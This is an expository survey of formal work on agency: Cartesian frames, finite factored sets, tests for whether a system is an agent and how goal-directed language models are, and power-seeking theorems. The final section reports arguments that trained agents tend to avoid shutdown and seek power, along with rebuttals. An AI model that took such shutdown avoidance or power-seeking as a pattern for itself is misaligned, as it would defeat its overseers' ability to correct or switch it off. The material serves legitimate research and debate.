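*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers. It calls two frames biextensionally equivalent, and treats them as describing the same situation, if their tables become identical once we merge duplicate rows and duplicate columns. Suppose an agent can ask for chocolate or not, and the environment offers either apples or oranges, with or without chocolate. The table then has four columns. If we stop distinguishing apples from oranges, because the agent likes them equally, the columns become duplicates in pairs and merge into two.

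Frames can also represent one agent inside another, which is hard in game theory because it treats players as separate. There are two basic kinds of subagent. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like a driver who has ruled out the country road. A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. If two people can move a sofa only by lifting together, the pair controls whether it moves. But each person's environment includes the other, so either can prevent the sofa from moving and neither alone can ensure that it does.

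Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these two kinds are enough to describe every subagent. Any subagent of a larger agent is a team member of some intermediate agent, which is the larger agent after it has given up some of its options. In the proof, the intermediate agent keeps only the options that the team can produce.

Cartesian frames are the same mathematical objects as Chu spaces, which mathematicians already knew as a common generalization of matrices, algebras and ordered sets, and which are closely linked to linear logic. Garrabrant's contribution was to interpret the rows as an agent's choices and to ask the questions that this interpretation suggests.

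### What the philosophers were promised

The 2021 paper predicted that the framework would "pay philosophical rent", and named some problems it might help with. One was the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. People make decisions using simplified descriptions of their situation, and the problem is what guarantees that the best act in the simplified description would also be the best in a fuller one. Frames make it easy to move between the two descriptions. Another problem was whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, or irrational individuals a rational one. Frames let us treat the group as an agent with its own options and judge it by the same standard as its members.

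But the paper solves neither problem, and the framework could hardly do so in its current form. "Best" and "rational" usually mean maximizing expected utility, which requires probabilities for the columns, and the paper leaves these to future work. Adding utilities looks easier because the cells can already contain numbers.

Another reader set out to check the results by machine, writing them in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language for proofs. This required restricting which frames were considered, because the collection of all frames is too large for HOL to treat as a set. Garrabrant thought little would be lost by considering only finite frames. Machine checking can catch mistakes in the proofs but cannot show that the definitions are good.

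### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant soon moved on to a different formalism, mainly because of how Cartesian frames represent time. The last post of the series had represented time by moving an agent's choices into the environment one by one. Suppose that Yosef chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe chooses the second and Yosef chooses the third. In Yosef's frame for the whole process, he does not observe Zoe's digit, because his first choice cannot depend on it. If we treat his first digit as part of the environment, he does observe Zoe's. Garrabrant proved that as we move more choices into the environment, the agent can only lose control and gain observations. But this method requires us to specify the order of events.

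In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) concluded that frames had mostly failed to capture time, and proposed a way to infer it. A finite factored set is a finite set of outcomes with a list of questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one outcome. For two coin flips, the factors could be how each coin landed, or how the first coin landed and whether the two matched. A set of four outcomes can be factored in four ways, counting the one whose only question is which outcome occurred, and a set of twelve in 13,638,241 ways. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these numbers until Garrabrant added them in 2021, so mathematicians had apparently paid them little attention.

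A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and X is before Y if Y's history contains all of X's. X and Y are orthogonal given a third variable Z if, for each value of Z, their histories given that value have no factor in common. Learning Z can link separate factors. If we learn that two coins matched, for example, the first coin's result reveals the second's, so the history of each result now includes both coins.

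The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects these definitions with probability. X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other.

The harder half of the proof starts from independence. Under such a distribution, the probability of any event is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' answers. X and Y are independent given Z if

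P(x, z) P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) P(z)

for all their values. If this holds for every distribution, the two sides must be the same polynomial. Polynomials split into irreducible pieces in only one way, much as whole numbers split into primes, and each piece of P(z) corresponds to a group of factors that learning z links together. Each piece has to divide either P(x, z) for every x or P(y, z) for every y. In the first case, X does not depend on that group of factors once we know z, and in the second case Y does not. So no factor can be in both histories.

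We can use the theorem to infer an order from data. Consider again a line that flips 11% of the bits sent over it. Let X be the bit sent, Y the bit received, and V whether they differ. Suppose that 30% of the bits sent are 1s, and that we have the statistics for X and Y but do not know which came first. V is independent of X but not of Y, because 22% of the received 1s are errors and only 5% of the received 0s are. If the independence of X and V is no coincidence, they are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors. Since Y and V together determine X, every factor in X's history is in Y's history or V's, and so must be in Y's. By the same argument, Y's history contains all of V's, which is not empty. Y's history therefore contains all of X's and at least one factor more, so X came strictly before Y.

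A causal graph with only X and Y as nodes fits these data equally well whichever way the arrow points. The factored set distinguishes the two cases by also considering V, a variable computed from X and Y. The inference fails if the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, because V is then independent of both X and Y, and no factored set can make V orthogonal to both. Garrabrant lists a similar case, in which four outcomes are equally likely, as a major obstacle to applying the theory to probabilities for logical statements.

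A model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it does not record which factor is the agent. Garrabrant also suggested a new definition of observation, in which an agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event does not happen, to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event will happen. The first condition amounts to saying that agents cannot affect what they observe. This was a theorem about Cartesian frames, and its use here as a condition supports the view that it was mostly a matter of definition.

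### What factored space models add to causal graphs

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in more standard terms, gives a more elegant proof of the main theorem and compares the approach with causal graphs in detail. It uses the term "structural independence" for orthogonality.

Causal graphs can fail to capture the independences among variables when some are functions of others. Let X be the marks of all the students in a class, Y the average mark, and Z a report of the average that contains random error. Z is independent of X given Y, because the report depends on the marks only through the average. Z is also independent of Y given X, because the marks determine the average. In any graph, by the rule about blocked paths, these two independences would imply that Z is independent of X and Y together, which is false. So no graph on these three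 variables has exactly the right independences, but a factored space with one factor for each student and one for the reporting error does.

This matters whenever we want to describe something at two levels, such as a gas by its molecules and by its temperature. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that whenever a graph captures a distribution's independences exactly, some factored space does too, and that the converse is false. To translate a graph, they give each variable a separate factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. These factors look much like Rubin's potential outcomes. If smoking causes tar, for example, there is one factor for the tar a person would have as a smoker and another for the tar they would have as a nonsmoker.

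They also strengthened the theorem. An independence that is not structural can disappear after an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities. If we flip two fair coins, the result of the first is independent of whether they match. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, learning that the first landed heads raises the probability of a match from 50% to 51%.

The main theorem generalizes the rule about blocked paths, so it covers independence between variables but not the effects of interventions, and it does not involve agents. The paper mentions understanding agents only as a possible application, for systems that we describe by their goals or whose actions depend on a model of the consequences.

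### How fruitful the two ideas have been

Cartesian frames offer a new way to state some older questions but have not settled any. Factored sets bear on the old question of how much we can learn about causes from statistics alone. Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already published part of the answer, a method for pairs of yes-or-no variables based on the same kind of independence. Because this question is about causation, progress on it is little evidence of whether definitions of agency are fruitful.

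Both theories have results that cover a whole class of systems. The theorem about control and observation holds for every frame with at least one column, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines. The fundamental theorem of factored sets is much more substantial, because it gives an exact condition connecting shared factors and probabilities, which are defined separately.

Given a finite table, a program can work out what the agent controls and observes by going through the rows and columns. Producing the table is the hard part. The theory gives no method for finding the rows that belong to a bacterium or a neural network, and it allows a table in which a coin "chooses" how to land. A frame assumes that something makes choices, so it cannot help us decide whether anything does. For factored sets, the 2021 paper left open whether any program can determine whether a particular order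 in time follows from a given list of independences. A program could look for counterexamples in larger and larger models, but without a limit on their size, failing to find one would never prove that the order follows.

Garrabrant hoped that a decent-sized group of people would come to use frames as readily as the standard model, in which an agent and its environment exchange actions and observations. The web page of *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* lists more than fifty posts and comments that link to it, the latest from November 2025. Eleven are the other posts in the series, seventeen are comments, and many of the rest are announcements, prize lists or surveys of the field. Perhaps half a dozen have titles that suggest related technical work, including one that translates frames into another formalism and several on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings. The list covers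 only LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it would miss any use in philosophy journals or engineering. In one of the most enthusiastic reviews listed, Ben Pace values the introduction mainly for the philosophical idea that people have more agency the more facts they can force to be true.

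## Tests for whether a system is an agent

Cartesian frames do not help decide which things make choices. A definition that settled this would do for systems what Turing's did for functions. Turing's definition classifies every function as computable or not, and Church's very different definition classifies them the same way, although no program can do the sorting in general. Since 2018, researchers at DeepMind and several British universities have proposed three tests for agents. A thermostat is a good test case because it is about the simplest thing anyone has seriously described as having a goal.

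### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something when this helps us predict what it will do. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. But for the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a short description that predicts a lot, while a mechanical description of its neural network is a huge list of weights.

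*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation that takes a record of what a system sensed and did. The paper describes a device by a rule that links what it has sensed and done so far to its next action. It describes an agent by a goal, and assumes that the agent usually takes the best action for that goal and otherwise errs at random.

1. Work out how probable the recorded actions are under each device rule, and average over the rules.
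2. Do the same for agents, averaging over goals and error rates.
3. If agents and devices seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is the agent average divided by the sum of the two averages.

The experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices could react only to their last move and to what was in the cell ahead. Each agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better description.

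| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path that changes direction is attributed to an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals. If agents must keep one goal throughout, the figure is 92.1 and the device description is favoured. They accept that the result depends on the observer in this way, and call it a subjective probability.

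Allowing every computable rule as a device, with shorter programs counting as more likely, may make the test less arbitrary, but it limits how much evidence we can gather for an agent. One of those programs takes any goal and computes the best actions for it. We can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding a program of fixed length, and evidence for an agent can never exceed the limit set by that length, however long we watch. The universality that made Turing's definition so robust makes it harder here to distinguish agents from devices. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs for running time as well. Devices are then penalized for the time they spend planning and agents are not, so everything may look like an agent. To offset this, they propose handicapping agents by doubling the penalty on the length of their goals, but the theory does not determine how large the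 handicap should be.

A thermostat's behaviour can be described by a rule, "if it is cold, turn on the heating", or by a goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The two descriptions are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent.

### Whether the behaviour would change if its effects did

A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water as well as a plug that a plumber chose. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a test based only on what a system actually does may mistake the rock for an agent. They add that when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, the record of its behavior is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal could not shorten it. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If the pipe were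 wider, the plumber would choose a bigger plug, but the rock would be the same size.

They make this exact with interventions on causal models. They pair each variable with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three cells and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy, and the other two mechanisms are how slippery the ice is and how the cheese is placed. The mouse should choose right, but if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the opposite way, a mouse that had learned this would choose left.

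The procedure takes the results of experiments on all the variables and mechanisms:

1. For each pair, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If so, draw an arrow. In the example, this gives arrows to the mouse's policy from both the ice and the cheese.
2. Separate ends from means by cutting connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its policy stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. If its choice no longer affects its position, its policy stops responding to anything.
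3. Label a variable as a decision if its policy responds to something as an end, and label that end as a goal. Connected decisions and goals belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change the experimenter makes, and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to impose any fixed relation between a variable and its causes. Each agent's decisions must affect its own goals, and no two agents may share a goal. Only decisions may respond to other mechanisms in the way step 2 detects.

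The procedure finds every decision because the experimenter can wire a goal to copy the decision and then reverse the wiring. An optimal agent first chooses 1 and then must switch to 0, and the switch exposes the decision. But the guarantee that nothing else gets labelled a decision comes almost directly from the last assumption, so the theorem is weaker than the completeness theorem for causal effects, which assumes only the graph. The assumptions can also fail in interesting cases. For example, if a robot and a human both want what the human wants, the procedure merges them into one agent.

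An installed thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process of training a program by reward as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

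### Scoring behaviour against a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them. The paper goes back to Dennett's idea of prediction, but its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a degree instead of a yes or no.

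The input is a policy, a model of its environment and a utility function. For each level of expected utility that any policy could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent agents of every level of competence that pursue the goal and have no other tendencies. Among them, find the one, π*, that best predicts the observed behaviour. The score is its advantage over blind guessing,

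MEG = E[Σ (log π*(d | s) − log 1/n)],

where the sum runs over decisions, d is the action taken, s is what the system could observe and n is the number of available actions.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, and the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. In this case MEG equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move, so a mouse that went toward the cheese 89% of the time would score 0.5 bits, the capacity of a communication line that flips 11% of its bits. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese.

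MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score does not depend on the zero point or unit of utility. The score is zero for a policy that acts at random or cannot affect the goal. It is highest when the policy is the only optimal one or, oddly, the only worst one, so a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

Their most interesting theorem is that if decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. They prove it by giving each intermediate state the average utility of what follows it. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so any prediction based on the later goal can also be made from the intermediate one. An observer therefore doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead, since a system that steers next week's outcomes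 through tomorrow's will already appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's.

A working thermostat gets the maximum MEG score if, at each reading, one of its two settings is better than the other. That is one bit per reading, or 60 bits after 60 readings, more than a person can score on a single choice among a few options. MEG measures how much evidence of goal-directedness the behaviour provides, and longer records provide more. MEG can also score the rock as highly as the plumber. If we treat the rock's size as a decision among ten sizes, only one of which fits the pipe, both score 3.3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG covers only the conditions in which the system was observed, and suggest that computing it under interventions may help.

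### What the gridworld scores showed

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on a grid of 4 by 10 cells, where an agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. At each move, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one cell closer to the cliff. The paper reports one score for the actual reward function and another for the best-fitting reward function found using a small neural network, both in natural-log units (about 1.44 bits each).

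When MacDermott and colleagues tested an optimal policy with a goal one square wide, the score for the actual reward was 37.8. For goals two, three and four squares wide, it was 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The broad decline makes sense because more policies succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The best-fit score stayed between 32 and 36, since the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this well. The best fit should never score lower than the actual reward, but for the one-square goal it scored only 34.3. The search must have missed the best fit, and the researchers warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

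In another experiment, they added random moves to the policy. With 10% random moves, the score for the actual reward was 2.4, while the best-fit score was 26.1. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The score for the actual reward was probably so low at 10% because MEG models imperfect agents as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a random move is as likely to go over the cliff as to waste a step.

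### Goal-directedness in language models

MEG is little use for a language model's text, because any system with fixed behaviour has the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead asked how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. They define goal-directedness as

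(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

A model scores 0.75 if it builds a 16.5 cm tower when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm.

The third quantity is the difficult one. Everitt and colleagues put eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. The models could measure the blocks as often as they liked, with an error of about 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers had it measure single blocks as a separate task, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made the same errors but always chose the blocks it judged tallest. The second task was to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of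 nearly equal height. The third was to build such towers despite random disruptions, and the fourth combined the third with measuring.

They ran every task 30 times for each number of blocks, in March and April 2025. No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

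The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property of a model. All eight models are now well out of date, so the method matters more than the ranking. The method's weak point is its estimate of ability. A model that can measure and build but is bad at combining the two would look unmotivated. Developers may also have trained models to be brief, in which case a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing a different goal effectively. Since the prompt supplies the goal, the score cannot be used to identify a model's other goals.

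Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suspect the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

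Arghal and colleagues then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions got around 70% of the cells right, with the walls blurred and the goal usually close to its true place. Of the model's moves, 82.5% were optimal on the reconstructed map, including 57.9% of those that were mistakes on the real map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from false beliefs and not from a lack of purpose. This may overstate the case, because some mistakes would look optimal even on a map with random errors. The model's moves also fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one. When they altered the internal activity, the model's behaviour changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have not established that the model uses the map they reconstructed.

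### The frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test could sort systems once and for all. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer:

- Boundary. A person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
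- Source of action. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
- Goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees" perfectly.
- Adaptation. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

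They call a set of such choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not define a frame mathematically or give a proof.

Kenton and colleagues had already conceded much of this with a thermometer example. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision and accuracy its goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out accuracy instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. All three models reasonably describe the same system.

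Information and causation have been fruitful even though they too depend on an assumed model, but in those fields mistaken assumptions have consequences. A code built to get the most out of a line that flips 11% of its bits will fail on one that flips 20%, and a randomized trial can contradict an effect derived from the wrong causal graph. Some mistakes about agency also have consequences. Anyone who takes an installed thermostat for an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense will wrongly expect it to cope with a rewired heater. But no experiment can show whether the thermostat's designers belong inside the system's boundary. Two people can agree about everything a thermostat does, and would do under any change, and still disagree about whether it is an agent, whereas two engineers who agree on a line's probabilities must agree on its capacity.

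The choice of frame seems less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim. They themselves suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and someone who wants to know whether a system will adapt to a new environment has a good reason to leave its designers out of the frame. A theory of frames might be useful if it included rules for converting results from one frame to another, as physicists convert velocities between reference frames, but nobody has supplied such rules.

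### How the tests do on the four questions

Tests for agency disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. One gives it about even odds, another counts it as an agent only if we include its designers, and a third gives it the maximum score. Logicians had a reason to think they had found something real when Church's and Turing's definitions of computation turned out to match, but the tests for agency provide no such reason.

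Kenton and colleagues did settle some narrower questions. Tom Everitt, who worked on all but the earliest of these measures, had earlier worked with others on a recommender system that optimizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the user's actual clicks. They concluded from a causal diagram that the system would have no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues used their procedure to show that this depends on where the model of the user came from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people would change the model, and so the system's behaviour. The diagram had left out this dependence. The correction is useful, but the mistake was made within the same small research programme.

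The theorem about means and ends holds for every causal model of the relevant kind and follows from little more than the definition of MEG. The recovery theorem is exact but assumes part of its conclusion. Neither theorem sets a limit on what agents or non-agents can do.

The tests' main strength is that they have a procedure. Anyone with a small simulated environment can compute MEG on a laptop, and Everitt and colleagues' method works on commercial language models through their ordinary interface. The tests are harder to apply outside simulations, because MEG requires running different policies in the environment, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires changing mechanisms in ways the system can learn about.

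So far the field has taken more from other fields than it has contributed to them. Everitt and colleagues adapted some of their measures from psychologists' tests of how long people persist at a task with diminishing rewards. The field is most likely to contribute to causal inference, where many machine learning methods assume that a change in one mechanism leaves the others alone. For example, the relation between altitude and temperature is the same in every country, however mountainous. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when one of the mechanisms is an agent's policy, and their procedure could find those cases. In the 1970s, economists noticed a version of this problem without a formal definition of an agent, when Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when governments change policy.

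## Power-seeking theorems

We may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing what it wants. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI with a goal would try to stay switched on, keep its goal, improve itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would share a few intermediate aims that help with many goals. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and one that calculates digits of π both get more done if they stay switched on.

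Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that these fears project human ambitions onto machines. So the formal work started from a question people were already arguing about, which is rare among attempts to formalize agency.

### Power as average success

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already built a formal model of agents that move resources around, but it assumed that the agents' goals depend on resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dropped that assumption. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in a Markov decision process by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

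POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s for the reward function R, with later rewards discounted by γ. E averages over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step.

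Suppose an agent can go to one of three states, from which it cannot return, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

- In the shutdown state, the agent can only stay where it is. It gets the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of this state is 1/2.
- In the right-hand room there are two states, and the agent can stay in either. It picks the one with the higher reward. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so POWER is 2/3.
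- In the left-hand room there are also two states, with rewards a and b. The agent enters at the state with reward a and can stay there, but each time it visits the other state it has to come straight back.

In the left-hand room, the agent stays put if a is larger and alternates if b is larger. Alternating gives rewards b, a, b, a, ..., worth (b + γa)/(1 + γ) per step. The value in both cases is (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), which averages (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. The left-hand room therefore has more POWER than shutdown and less than the right-hand room, as one would expect.

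POWER also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose one roommate chooses tonight's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will both live next year. The one who chooses the shop has more POWER if γ is close to 0, and the one who chooses the home has more if γ is close to 1.

### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If only shutdown has a reward, shutdown has the most POWER. In some cases, most agents also don't move towards POWER. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theory, describes a case in which about 91% of reward functions favour a state with no further choices over one with a choice still to come. To make a general statement about "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues needed a way of counting them that did not depend on a particular distribution.

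The theorems rely on counting permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. In a simplified Pac-Man game, Pac-Man can walk into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
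| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Escaping is best in four cases out of six. The same holds for any three different numbers, so the result doesn't depend on how likely each number is. In this sense, a statement is true for most reward functions if, for every reward function, it is true of at least as many permutations as its opposite is, so "most" can mean exactly half.

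The main theorem compares two states, s and s′. Turner and colleagues say that s contains a copy of the options at s′ if we can swap some pairs of states so that every possible future from s′ becomes a possible future from s. In the example, the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room. The theorem is that if s contains such a copy, it has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions, and for most distributions over them, whatever the value of γ. A similar theorem covers actions. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent cannot reach otherwise, and one part contains a copy of the other, then going to the larger part is optimal for most reward functions.

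To see why a copy is enough, take a reward function R under which s′ is the better place to be, and let R′ be the same function after the swap. Then

V*(s′ under R′) ≤ V*(s under R) < V*(s′ under R) ≤ V*(s under R′).

The first inequality holds because everything s′ offers after the swap was on offer at s before it. The middle one is the assumption that s′ is better under R. The last holds because, after the swap, s offers everything that s′ offered before. So s is better under R′. Swapping twice gives back the original function, so no two reward functions become the same one after the swap. Each reward function that favours s′ therefore has its own partner that favours s. This means the functions that favour s′ can't outnumber those that favour s. The same pairing works for distributions over reward functions.

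Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also considered agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. Only where they can end up matters to these agents. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so if there are at least two other states in which it could stay for good, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The full game of Pac-Man has thousands of such states and only one "game over" screen. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally prevent us from switching them off "if physically possible". They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

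### Dropping optimality

No trained system is optimal in any but the simplest environments. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli therefore looked for the property that made the proof work, and concluded in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that optimality was unnecessary. It is enough that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker.

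Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and escaping. A decision-maker is n-retargetable from A to B if every parameter setting that makes it favour A has n permutations that make it favour B, and no two settings share any of these permutations. So among the permutations of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. For example, suppose a machine reads a number from 1 to 6 and shuts down only if the number is 1. It is 5-retargetable from shutting down to running because 1 can be swapped with each of the other five numbers, and five of the six settings keep it running.

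The parameter can also be the reward function that a developer gives to a training process. The decision is then what the trained system does, so there is no need to assume that training produces an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has five possible first moves, one of which is climbing down a ladder. A simple learning algorithm tries the moves, estimates their rewards and then keeps choosing the best. They show that this algorithm is 4-retargetable, which means that the reward functions for which it favours the other four moves outnumber those for which it favours the ladder by at least four to one.

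But suppose that every first move except climbing down kills the player. If the rewards attach to moves, the same algorithm will usually choose a fatal one, but if they attach to final outcomes, most reward functions make staying alive the better choice. The theorem implies a tendency towards the larger set of whatever we permute, so it predicts power-seeking only if an agent needs power to reach that set.

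The generality is also a drawback for anyone who wants a theory of agents. An agent that always picks the worst outcome for its own goal avoids death in four of the six rows of the Pac-Man table, just like one that picks the best. The theorem covers both this agent and the machine that reads a number, which has no goal at all, because it counts outcomes and does not depend on anything being useful to anyone.

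### Agents outside their training data

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind applied the permutation argument to trained agents in 2023. David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes their result. An agent learns some reward function in training. The only constraint is that pursuing this function must lead to the best behaviour in the states the agent visited, so the rewards of unvisited states can be anything. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits.

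The agent now faces a new situation where it can either shut down or move to other unfamiliar states, including one where it can stay for good. If a reward function makes shutting down strictly better than staying there, swapping the rewards of the two states gives another function that fits the training data equally well. A sufficiently patient agent that learned this second function would not shut down. If there were nine states where the agent could stay for good, shutting down would be best for at most about one reward function in ten.

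Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. Somebody who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one, and adding more bad options, such as scaring children with the snake, hardly makes walking away less likely. Language models likewise apply what they have learned to new cases. This seems right, but systems sometimes learn the wrong thing and apply that instead. One agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The theorem assumes an answer to the empirical question of how often, and in which direction, what a trained system learns differs from what its developers intended.

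### A large harmless region

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad uses the original theorem to argue against the conclusion drawn from it. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in both rooms, and the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to go there.

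A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then we could make agents safe by building them a Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much the same and treat them like one shutdown state. This reply is more plausible, but it means we can't predict what agents will do by counting states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on such a count.

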